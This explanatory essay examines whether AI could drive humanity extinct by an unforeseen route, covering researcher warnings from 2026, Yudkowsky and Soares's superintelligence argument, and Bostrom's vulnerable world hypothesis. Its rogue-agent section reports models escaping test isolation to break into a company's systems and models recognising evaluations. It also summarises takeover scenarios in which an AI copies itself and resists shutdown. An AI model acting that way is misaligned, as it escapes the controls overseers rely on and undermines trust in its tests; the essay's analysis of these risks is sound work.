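# Could AI cause human extinction by a route nobody has foreseen?

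## What an unforeseen route to extinction would be

Some people who build artificial intelligence, and some who study it from outside, think it could kill every human being. They usually point to known dangers, such as an engineered pandemic. An unforeseen route to extinction would be one that nobody has identified, because it depends on a discovery nobody has made or combines familiar things in a way nobody has thought of. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely such a route is, and about whether anyone can say anything useful about its likelihood.

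### The warnings of September 2026

Specialists had argued about extinction by AI for years. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's repeated warnings. The argument reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and explained why on the social platform X. Coxon had spent three years on the early training of AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers seriously think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people want), agreed, writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at more than 10% within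 the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts at length. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Hubinger in almost the same words, and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, also reports Coxon's warning.

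The two statements are narrower than most of the headlines about them. Coxon's most quoted sentence describes what other people believe. His own view, as he told the BBC, is that without a slowdown there is "a strong chance that we could all die" soon (repeated in LaBossiere's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, 2026). Hubinger called the risk from existing models low. In a follow-up that appears in Malwarebytes' *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?* (2026), he worries about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task, and recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same.

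GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how humanity would die. Coxon listed abilities, saying that future systems would "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". None of these is a way of killing people, though a discovery that nobody expects would fall under revolutionizing a field.

The common response was "but how?". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* put the question in nearly those words, and so did Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. Other critics had different complaints. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post vague, but her main complaint was that it lacked evidence of specific misconduct and a proposal that regulators could act on. Ball objected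 to the framing itself, which he thinks the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Suspicion about motives may well be reasonable when two companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, but it has no bearing on whether a route to extinction exists.

### Extinction, and what people confuse with it

Extinction means the death of every human being. A disaster with survivors is a catastrophe rather than extinction, even if it is the worst in history. More than eight billion people are alive, so an event that killed 99.99% of them would leave over 800,000. Such an event would be a route to extinction only if the survivors later died out.

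People often use "extinction" to refer to two other outcomes, collapse and loss of control. Collapse is the breakdown of states, trade and the supply of food and power. It could kill billions and still leave people alive in many places. Loss of control means that AI systems escape human direction. Its extreme form is a takeover, in which an AI, or people using one, gain power that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. A takeover might lead to extinction, or it might leave everybody alive but powerless. Philosophers use the broader term "existential catastrophe" for extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including a lasting loss of control over its future. Because the term includes extinction, a person's probability of existential catastrophe can't be lower than their probability of extinction, and it may be much higher.

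Quoted figures mix all of these outcomes. Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher who spoke up in September, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". A month earlier, Fortune (2026) printed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades alongside a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the future will go "really, really badly", which is a different event with no stated date. According to the Axios explainer, some people use p(doom), the informal shorthand for such guesses, to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean collapse or loss of control. A few writers are more careful. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he will use "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. A researcher at RAND,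 the American policy research organisation, explained in Scientific American that the team there would count only "a complete wipeout of our species" as extinction. Hubinger's figure, read literally, belongs with these stricter uses, because he wrote of killing all humans.

### What a route is

A route is the chain of events and the physical means by which extinction would come about. Many well-known scenarios describe the events but not the physical means. In Bostrom's example of the paperclip maker, which Walsh retells, people give a superintelligent AI the goal of producing paperclips, and it turns all available matter into them, humans included. The story doesn't explain how the machine would overpower eight billion people. Walsh objects to this omission, arguing that intelligence is different from power and that anyone covering the planet in factories would have to deal with planning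 offices, courts and protesters. The dangers in the Axios explainer are incomplete in a similar way, because an AI could evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown without killing anyone.

An incomplete route may still be a real danger, because a person can have good reason to expect a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether we are in that situation. A listed route is one that somebody has described well enough for researchers to study how many people it would reach, how fast, and what would stop it. An unforeseen route has no such description, so researchers can't study it in this way.

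### Three degrees of the unforeseen

The mildest case is a known route with unknown details. For Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporters privately asked AI leaders what worried them most, and nearly all named a pathogen that spreads too quietly, widely and quickly to stop. The reporters consider this plausible but not likely. Nobody knows which organism it would be, who would make it or where it would appear, but governments can still prepare for it, for instance by watching for unusual outbreaks.

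Another kind of unforeseen route is an unknown discovery in a known field. People can name the branch of science the danger might come from, but nobody has made the discovery yet. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* suggests that an AI might become destructive by becoming exceptionally intelligent, or that "highly destructive ideas" might be within reach of minds only slightly better than human ones. In the second case, the danger could arrive well before superintelligence. Governments could watch the field, but they could not test a defence against the discovery before someone made it.

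The last degree is a route nobody has conceived. Walsh calls this scenario "We'll never know" and compares trying to imagine it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. It is the first of his five scenarios, which he orders roughly from vaguest to most precise and, he argues, from least to most probable. He doesn't calculate these probabilities, and anyone who expects superintelligence soon will probably disagree with his ranking. A route can also belong here without any new science, if every part is familiar to somebody but nobody has put the parts together in the order that would cause extinction.

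The borders between these depend on how specific people make the entries on their lists. "Engineered pandemic" is fairly specific, but "something biological" would cover almost any future discovery in the life sciences, and adding "something physical" would make a list complete but useless. Two people can therefore agree about what might happen and still disagree about whether it was foreseen. The definition of a listed route can settle such cases, because a route isn't listed until its entry is specific enough for someone to study how the deaths would happen.

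### Unforeseen by whom?

Specialists may already be familiar with a danger that is new to the public. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that models recognise when researchers are testing them, and that this was once science fiction but is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Governments may also be surprised by something a model's makers have seen for months if officials cannot examine the model. GDN Online relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government's AI testing institute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson would not confirm or deny this, saying only that the institute still worked closely with the company.

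A route to extinction is unforeseen in the full sense only if no person knows every step of it. An epidemiologist and a power grid engineer might each know half of a dangerous combination and never meet, or an AI might work out a route that no human has. Someone who does think of a new way to kill on a large scale has good reason to keep quiet, so published lists probably omit some routes that people know about, and a route's absence from them is weak evidence that nobody has thought of it. Routes that only a few people know about also matter for prevention, because a danger that ten experts understand and no official has heard of can do as much harm as one that nobody understands.

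### The roles AI could play

The role AI plays in a route to extinction is a separate matter from how surprising the route is. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman have published a classification, which Gowers mentions, of the ways AI might kill everyone, with an example scenario for each class. Four roles for AI are enough to cover unforeseen routes.

Someone who wants to do harm can use AI to supply knowledge or labour they lack. Laboratories can also use AI to speed up science and discover something that makes mass killing easier, even if nobody intends any harm at the time. The physicist Michael Nielsen sees the main danger here, in the raw power that superintelligence would give and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

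In the third role, AI is a rogue agent with its own aims. This is Hubinger's worry, and small incidents have given it some support. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that after similar incidents, Anthropic at first mainly blamed its own operations and later also blamed its models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that these had "generally been security incidents", which better security practice could address. Both readings fit the facts. The models acted outside their bounds without anyone asking them to, but nothing they did brought a means of killing people any closer.

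Finally, AI can be part of a system that fails. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the most likely way for humanity to die begins when "we have deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere" and society can no longer run without it. Christiano then imagined all those systems turning on people, but dependence alone might be enough to cause extinction. If AI systems run the supply of power and food, they could fail together without aiming to harm anybody.

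Here are four short examples, sorted by what is unforeseen and by what AI does in them.

| Example | What is unforeseen | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small group gets an AI's help to make and release a pathogen | Only the details; the route is known | Tool in human hands |
| AI-driven research in an established science turns up a cheap means of mass killing, and someone uses it | The discovery; the field is known | Accelerator of research |
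| A superintelligence that wants people out of its way kills them by a method no human has imagined | The whole route | Agent with its own aims |
| AI systems that run power, food and defence react to one another in an order nobody modelled, and the survivors cannot recover | The whole route, although every part is familiar | Part of a system that fails |

Other pairings are possible. A hostile AI could use an ordinary pathogen, and a person with a grudge could stumble on a weapon that no scientist had thought of. So an argument that rules out one row may not rule out the others. For example, showing that AI will never have aims of its own would rule out the hostile superintelligence but not the cheap weapon.

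### Where people disagree

Some people hold that an AI far more intelligent than humans would find a route that humans cannot name in advance. Others expect the danger to come from the ways AI changes the world, either because faster science leads to a cheap means of mass killing or because familiar things combine in a way nobody planned. Some critics of both views argue that killing everyone is so hard that there are few workable routes, and that people can list them and guard against them. Others reply that if nobody can describe a danger, no estimate of its likelihood is justified, whether high or low.

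Part of this disagreement is about facts. An unforeseen route is unlikely if scientists usually see a dangerous discovery coming years ahead, and would still do so when AI does much of the research. It is much more likely if AI can get from an idea to a working weapon mostly by reasoning, without long rounds of experiment. The rest of the disagreement is about method, and better evidence may not settle it. People disagree about how much probability to set aside for "something else" after estimating every route on the list, and about how they could find out that they had set aside too much.

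## The view that a superior intelligence would find a route we cannot name

The best-known case for an unforeseen route comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. They don't claim to know how, but they argue that people can predict who would win a conflict with a superintelligence without predicting how, much as a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a master.

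Yudkowsky was pessimistic well before the book. In a post on April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge once submitted a science fiction story about a mind greater than a human one. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the same point to forecasting. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought that human models of the future would stop working at that point. He wrote that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He named physical extinction as one possible outcome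 and offered only analogies for the others.

If people could know nothing about minds greater than their own, they could not predict what such minds would lead to, extinction included. Yudkowsky's article *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects that premise. It argues that someone watching a much more intelligent agent will be less confident about what the agent will do next, but more confident about how things will end. Nobody can predict every move of a superhuman chess program, because anyone who could would play as well as the program does, but its programmers still know that it will try to win.

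A companion article, *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), adds the term "cognitively uncontainable" for an agent whose possible strategies people cannot all hold in their heads. In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people don't, so they would fail to recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. The article gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They would understand running river water over a surface, but they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

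*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same distinction in simpler language, according to Adler's review, by separating hard calls from easy ones. A hard call predicts the path events will take, which small changes can alter completely, while an easy call predicts where they will end up. For example, nobody can track the molecules of an ice cube in a cup of water, but everybody knows that it will melt. The steps by which a superintelligence would kill people are a hard call, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the deaths are an easy one.

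### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have aims that conflict with human survival.
2. It would be far better than people at finding plans that serve its aims.
3. The world is rich enough to contain workable plans that people have missed.
4. So it would get its way and everyone would die, even though people can't name the means in advance.

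*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's own introduction to the subject, has much the same structure. It argues that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that the result would be lethal. It calls human extinction "the expected outcome".

The conclusion leaves open whether the means would be new. A superintelligence might use an engineered pandemic, a widely recognized route, if that worked best. The third premise adds that blocking every known route would not make people safe.

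### What the chess example establishes

Suppose a beginner rated 800 plays a master rated 2300 on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rank players. Counting a win as one point and a draw as half, the beginner's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. Here d is 1500, which gives about 0.00018, or one point in roughly 5,600 games. The formula is less reliable for gaps this wide, but nobody would bet on the beginner.

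Yudkowsky points out that anyone can make well-calibrated predictions of the master's moves by giving every legal move the same probability, so that if there are 20 legal moves, each gets 5%. If the master makes 40 moves and always has 20 to choose from, a beginner who guesses this way has about one chance in 10^52 of predicting them all. The beginner can still be almost certain that the master will win.

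Yudkowsky explains the source of this confidence with an imaginary chess program he calls RandomBlue. It imitates Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by picking moves at random with the same probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. You expect the same moves from both programs on any single turn, yet you expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it. This is because a strange move by Deep Blue probably means it found something you missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your belief about the result therefore depends on knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, which a list of their probabilities doesn't include.

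I think this shows that the book is right on one point, which is that we can be nearly certain of an outcome without knowing how it will come about.

This view also offers a reply to people who dismiss a danger because nobody can describe it in detail. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has argued that fear of smarter-than-human AI has no rational basis, since nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would carry out to build one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same reasoning would dismiss every technology that doesn't exist yet. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example is limited, though, because Szilard and Einstein could describe a mechanism when they warned President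 Roosevelt in 1939, and nobody can do that for a route that nobody has conceived.

The chess example doesn't show how confident anyone should be about AI. The beginner can be confident because they know the rules, the master's goal and the results of many earlier games. By contrast, someone who knew in 1997 that Deep Blue would try to beat Kasparov, but not how much it had improved since losing to him in 1996, could not have confidently predicted who would win the rematch.

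### Would its aims conflict with human survival?

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it, but nobody writes the goals of a modern AI model. Developers train the model on large amounts of data and then study how it behaves, which is why Soares, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), describes such systems as "grown not crafted". This makes unwanted aims more plausible, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict than in chess, because knowing that a superintelligence is skilled isn't enough without knowing what it will want. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also have to claim that nearly any aims it might end up with would be fatal to humans.

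Two ideas support that claim. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any ability could have almost any goal, so a more intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily be kinder. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. A commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog gave the example that making paperclips and curing disease would both require a large industrial base and research in materials science. An AI that took this to extremes could kill people without hating them. It might use up what they need to live, or kill them because they could switch it off.

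Aaronson, a computer scientist who has done safety research at OpenAI, read a draft of the book. In a 2025 post also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he doesn't know whether goals and abilities are independent "in the sense that will matter in practice". He compared the thesis that they are independent to the belief that having a PhD doesn't make a person less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of the thesis in its strong forms, but didn't think the answer was obvious.

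Gowers used to have a more basic objection. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now calls his earlier arguments "layer-1", meaning the objections that first come to mind and already have well-known answers. Chess programs suggest one such answer. Deep Blue steered games towards wins whether or not it wanted anything, and the book's argument needs only an AI that steers the world as reliably.

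Even an AI with hostile aims might not kill everyone. Checkmate usually leaves plenty of the loser's pieces on the board, because the winner only has to trap the king. An AI might likewise take over and have no reason to hunt down the last survivors, or its aims might include some small regard for people. The chess analogy supports the prediction that the AI would get what it wants, but whether anyone would survive depends on what it wants.

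### How much better a planner would it be?

Bensinger and colleagues rely on the record of earlier AI systems. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against a human professional to never losing one against the best. They see a similar leap in predicting protein structures, where AI also spent little or no time at the level of top human experts. If that pattern holds for planning in general, the gap between a superintelligence and its human opponents could open very quickly.

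These successes relied on training feedback or data that an AI planning to kill everyone would lack. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one. AlphaFold couldn't learn to predict protein structures this way, and another commenter on Aaronson's post noted that it learned partly from experimental data. A program can't practise conquering the world against itself unless it has an accurate simulation of the world. That is a reason to expect slower progress than in Go, but people also plan without perfect simulations, and some do it far better than others.

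It is also hard to measure whether an AI is superior to humanity. Elo ratings come from games that people have played, and there is no comparable record of conflicts between humanity and AI. Surprising behaviour can't replace such a record, because an agent can be unpredictable without being superior. Yudkowsky himself notes that an AI might search among possibilities that humans find hard to handle and still be less competent than a human overall. Yampolskiy, who treats unpredictability as one of several impossibility results in AI safety, connects it to Rice's theorem, which states that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem covers harmless programs as well as dangerous ones, so although it helps explain why people might fail to foresee an AI's actions, it has no bearing on whether the AI would win.

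### Is the world rich enough?

Anyone who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can force a draw, even against a perfect player, so greater intelligence gives no advantage against them. Yudkowsky accepts this and says his reasoning fails in simple, closed domains, but he questions whether any domain is really closed. In his example, a computer playing noughts and crosses might use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The example is a joke, but it illustrates that people tend to count only the moves they recognise as part of the game, while the physical world allows many others.

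A more complex world gives the better planner more options, but it doesn't guarantee that a plan exists for every purpose. The starting position also matters. A chess master left with only a king cannot win, however weak the opponent, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. A superintelligence would begin with no factories or laboratories of its own, so it would have to acquire them or get people to act for it. How hard that would be depends on computers, money and institutions, and can't be inferred from the gap in intelligence.

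The air conditioner raises a similar problem. The engineers who invented it relied on facts that nobody in the 11th century knew, and that other people had established through centuries of experiments. A new superintelligence would start with roughly the facts that humans have already recorded. It could find combinations of those facts that everyone had overlooked, and there may be a great many, but it would have to discover any other facts it needed.

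In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a superintelligence would probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as a human. They concede that it would need some physical tests but doubt that these would delay it much. At that speed, a year of human thinking would take about 53 minutes. But a week-long experiment would still take a week, which would feel to such a mind like almost two centuries. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how many experiments have to be done one after another, which speed of thought doesn't determine.

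Aaronson's strongest reservation resembles the book's argument in that it predicts a result, in his case delay, without naming the cause. In the book's scenario, the AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the earth within days. A large part of him felt that there "must be practical bottlenecks" that the story had left out, but he didn't say which ones. Both sides are drawing on general experience, in his case that big engineering projects run into trouble nobody planned for.

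### Peoples who met unfamiliar weapons

People who hold this view often compare humanity to a society facing invaders whose weapons it has never seen, usually the Aztec empire during the Spanish conquest. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs could not have described a cannon or a cavalry charge, and within about two years their empire had fallen. The comparison shows that a society can lose to means for which it has no concept, and that a list of the enemies and weapons the Aztecs knew would have been a poor guide to the danger.

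The details of the conquest fit the argument less well. Cortés had only hundreds of Spaniards at first, and tens of thousands of indigenous allies did much of the fighting. The deadliest factor was smallpox, which killed a large part of the population in 1520. Neither side understood the disease, and nobody planned its spread. The epidemic strongly supports the idea of an unforeseen route, but it is weak evidence that superior planning would find one. The Spanish also arrived with weapons already made, after centuries of development in Europe, and they were not more intelligent than the people they conquered.

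The conquest of the Aztecs also did not end in their extinction. Well over a million people in Mexico still speak their language, Nahuatl. And the side with better weapons doesn't always win. Norse settlers brought iron weapons to North America around the year 1000 and soon left, partly, according to the sagas, because of fighting with the people who already lived there. An argument based only on conquests leaves out the cases in which the newcomers failed.

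### Scenarios as lower bounds

The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "One Extinction Scenario", describes one possible route to extinction, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't present it as a forecast. According to SuperSummary's study guide, it begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable. In the draft that Aaronson read, the AI copies itself across the internet and builds robot factories before it turns to nanotechnology. The scenario is for readers who ask how a program inside a computer could hurt anyone, which the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists among the questions the book answers.

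Holders of this view call the scenarios people can think of lower bounds. If people can think of a plan that would succeed with probability q, and a superintelligence could find that plan and many others, its best plan would succeed with probability at least q, because having more plans to choose from can't make the best one worse. The supplement contains a similar argument about technology, that whatever living cells already do must be physically possible and engineers may be able to do more.

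Physical lower bounds have a respectable history. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, if each bit took up 100 atoms. He knew this estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. The supplement praises his foresight, but reports that the storage element of a modern two-terabyte memory card is larger than his cube and holds about one fifty-seventh as much. Feynman was right about what was possible, but engineers still haven't reached that storage density more than sixty years later.

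For a plan, the argument works only if q, the probability of success, is meaningfully above zero. If a scenario relies on a machine that nobody has shown to be workable, q might be close to zero, and a lower bound that low gives almost no information. It is therefore useful for critics to look for flaws in a scenario, even if it was never meant as a prediction.

Evgenii, a commenter on Aaronson's post, complained that every such story reduces to "AI is indistinguishable from magic, we die", and that nobody can immediately falsify claims about machines that don't exist. The complaint has some merit, because if a critic shows that one method wouldn't work, a defender can always answer that the AI would find a better one. That answer is consistent with the argument, but anyone who would raise their estimate of the risk on seeing a sound scenario must also lower it if a thorough search finds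 none. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 20%, would raise it to 30% on seeing a sound scenario, and thinks there is a one in four chance that a thorough search will find one. If the search finds none, they must lower their estimate to about 17% to be consistent.

The premises are easier to test than the conclusion. Researchers can study whether more capable models keep the aims their developers intended, and whether better reasoning produces better results in messy physical tasks. Evidence that models do keep those aims, or that better reasoning does not improve those results, would weaken the book's case, and nobody would have to rule out every possible plan.

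### How reviewers have responded

Few of the reviewers who take the book seriously accept its certainty. The reviewer in *Book Review* agrees with it but would put "probably" before "dies". Aaronson is much less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares, but thinks a reader who accepts even a quarter of what they write should want governments to be more cautious about AI.

Paul Topping, a commenter on his post, objected that predictions of doom leave out the tools for controlling AI that people will have invented by then. He compared them to forecasting an asteroid strike a century from now while assuming that nobody gets better at deflecting asteroids. The objection is fair against any scenario in which only the AI improves. Soares answers that humanity wouldn't get a second try with superintelligence, so the tools would have to work the first time. He argues for an international ban on research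 towards developing superintelligence.

Gowers had put off reading the book, partly because he worried that it would force moral responsibilities on him. When another mathematician gave him a copy, he finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. His post of October 2026 repeats many of its arguments for people who haven't yet thought much about the subject, but he says he is "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anyone of a particular position. He has still joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research. Gowers joined because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and because the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He writes that even a small contribution from mathematicians would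 be worthwhile, because if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

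## The view that faster science could uncover a cheap means of mass killing

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on an AI having aims of its own. AI could also lead to extinction while doing only what people ask. It could speed up science until somebody discovers a cheap way to kill enormous numbers of people, which somebody might then use.

The worry is older than modern AI. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that helpful technologies are so entangled with dangerous ones that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". The economist Clancy (2023) quotes the line in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which examines whether faster science is worth its dangers.

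### The urn of inventions

The best-known modern version of this view is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls and none was black, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

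Nuclear weapons require material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have them. In his main illustration, Bostrom supposes that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials. A government might ban physics research, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and nobody could rid the world of the materials. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities.

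The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this example. It is the hypothesis that if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

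Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts an event as "devastation" if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion deaths, leaving nearly seven billion survivors. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but his argument is mostly about the weaker one, so someone could accept everything in the paper and still think extinction very unlikely.

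### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilisation by who causes the harm and why.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | An arms race in which whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed |
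| 2b | A great many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that starts a reaction and destroys the planet |

A cheap means of mass killing would be a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation would not last long. A weapon that does more damage per use can be harder to make and still qualify. A small nuclear bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, but a pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions after one release would.

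There is some evidence that such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, but they expected to survive the apocalypse themselves. Anyone who hopes to survive has a reason to avoid a weapon that would kill everyone, if they understand what it would do. Far fewer people may therefore be willing to knowingly cause extinction than to cause a catastrophe.

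Research could also cause a catastrophe by accident. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Kent (2026) recalls a dispute from 2000 about whether collider experiments could set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. Physicists had tried to reassure people by arguing that the probability was at most 2 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that, with roughly six billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean about 100,000 expected deaths. He was criticising the safety argument, and he treats the danger itself as speculative.

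### What AI adds

Bostrom's paper is about technology in general, while Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) focuses the argument on AI. He starts from the claim that any deep understanding of nature gives people power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He doesn't think people could have had the benefits without the danger.

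Nielsen then asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", meaning a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity, or at least kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one, but his candidates include an engineered virus, mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and nuclear weapons that amateurs could build. The shortage of suitable material is still an obstacle to building such nuclear weapons, and he accepts that on their own they would not directly threaten humanity's existence.

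If a recipe for mass killing exists, superintelligence could quickly find it, when people might have taken centuries or never found it. It would also reduce the expertise and money needed to follow the recipe. An AI could do just one of these things, either by making a known weapon easier to build or by discovering a weapon that only a large laboratory could make. Nielsen expects both, because anyone who can build one artificial mind as good as a great scientist can run a million copies of it.

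In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen criticises his own essay. He admits that his version of the hypothesis is more extreme than Bostrom's, since Bostrom's black ball could be expensive and difficult to make. He had also treated a rogue superintelligence as a recipe for ruin, although the first one would probably cost an enormous amount to build. He thinks cheap ones would follow. He concedes he has no complete plan for preventing any of this.

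### The arithmetic of the urn

A toy model shows how the number of discoveries affects the risk. Suppose that each major discovery has the same small chance q of being ruinous, meaning that it leads to extinction, and that the discoveries are independent. Humanity survives N discoveries only if all of them are safe, so the chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If the risk per discovery, q, is 1 in 100,000, then a thousand discoveries carry a total risk of about 1%, ten thousand about 9.5%, and a hundred thousand about 63%. As long as the total risk is small, it is roughly q times the number of discoveries, so doing ten times as much science has about the same effect as making each discovery ten times as dangerous.

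Nobody has measured q, and the value here is only an illustration, but history gives some information about it. Suppose humanity has already made 10,000 major discoveries. If q were 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 22,000, so q is probably lower than that. If q were 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 90%, close to the 100% we would expect if no ruinous discovery existed, so the fact that no recipe is known is poor evidence against a q that small.

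The formula also implies that the risk of ruin approaches 100% as N grows, but only if q is above zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls and a 50% chance that q is 1 in 50,000. Their average q is still 1 in 100,000, but their estimate of the risk never goes above 50%, however many discoveries scientists make.

### If AI only brings discoveries forward

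Suppose scientists make 100 major discoveries a year without AI and 1,000 a year with it. If each discovery carries a risk, q, of 1 in 100,000, AI raises the risk over the next decade from 1% to 9.5%. But without AI, scientists would make the same 10,000 discoveries within a century, with the same total risk.

The difference would still matter to people alive today, most of whom will die of other causes within a century. But AI would raise the total risk only if it found things people would never have found, or if slower discovery would make humanity safer.

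Clancy gives a reason to think that slower science could be safer. He imagines a philanthropist whose grants make science more efficient and so bring forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer deadly viruses. Meanwhile, AI companies might be developing a defence on a schedule that the grants don't affect. In that case, the grants would only lengthen the time during which the weapon exists without a defence.

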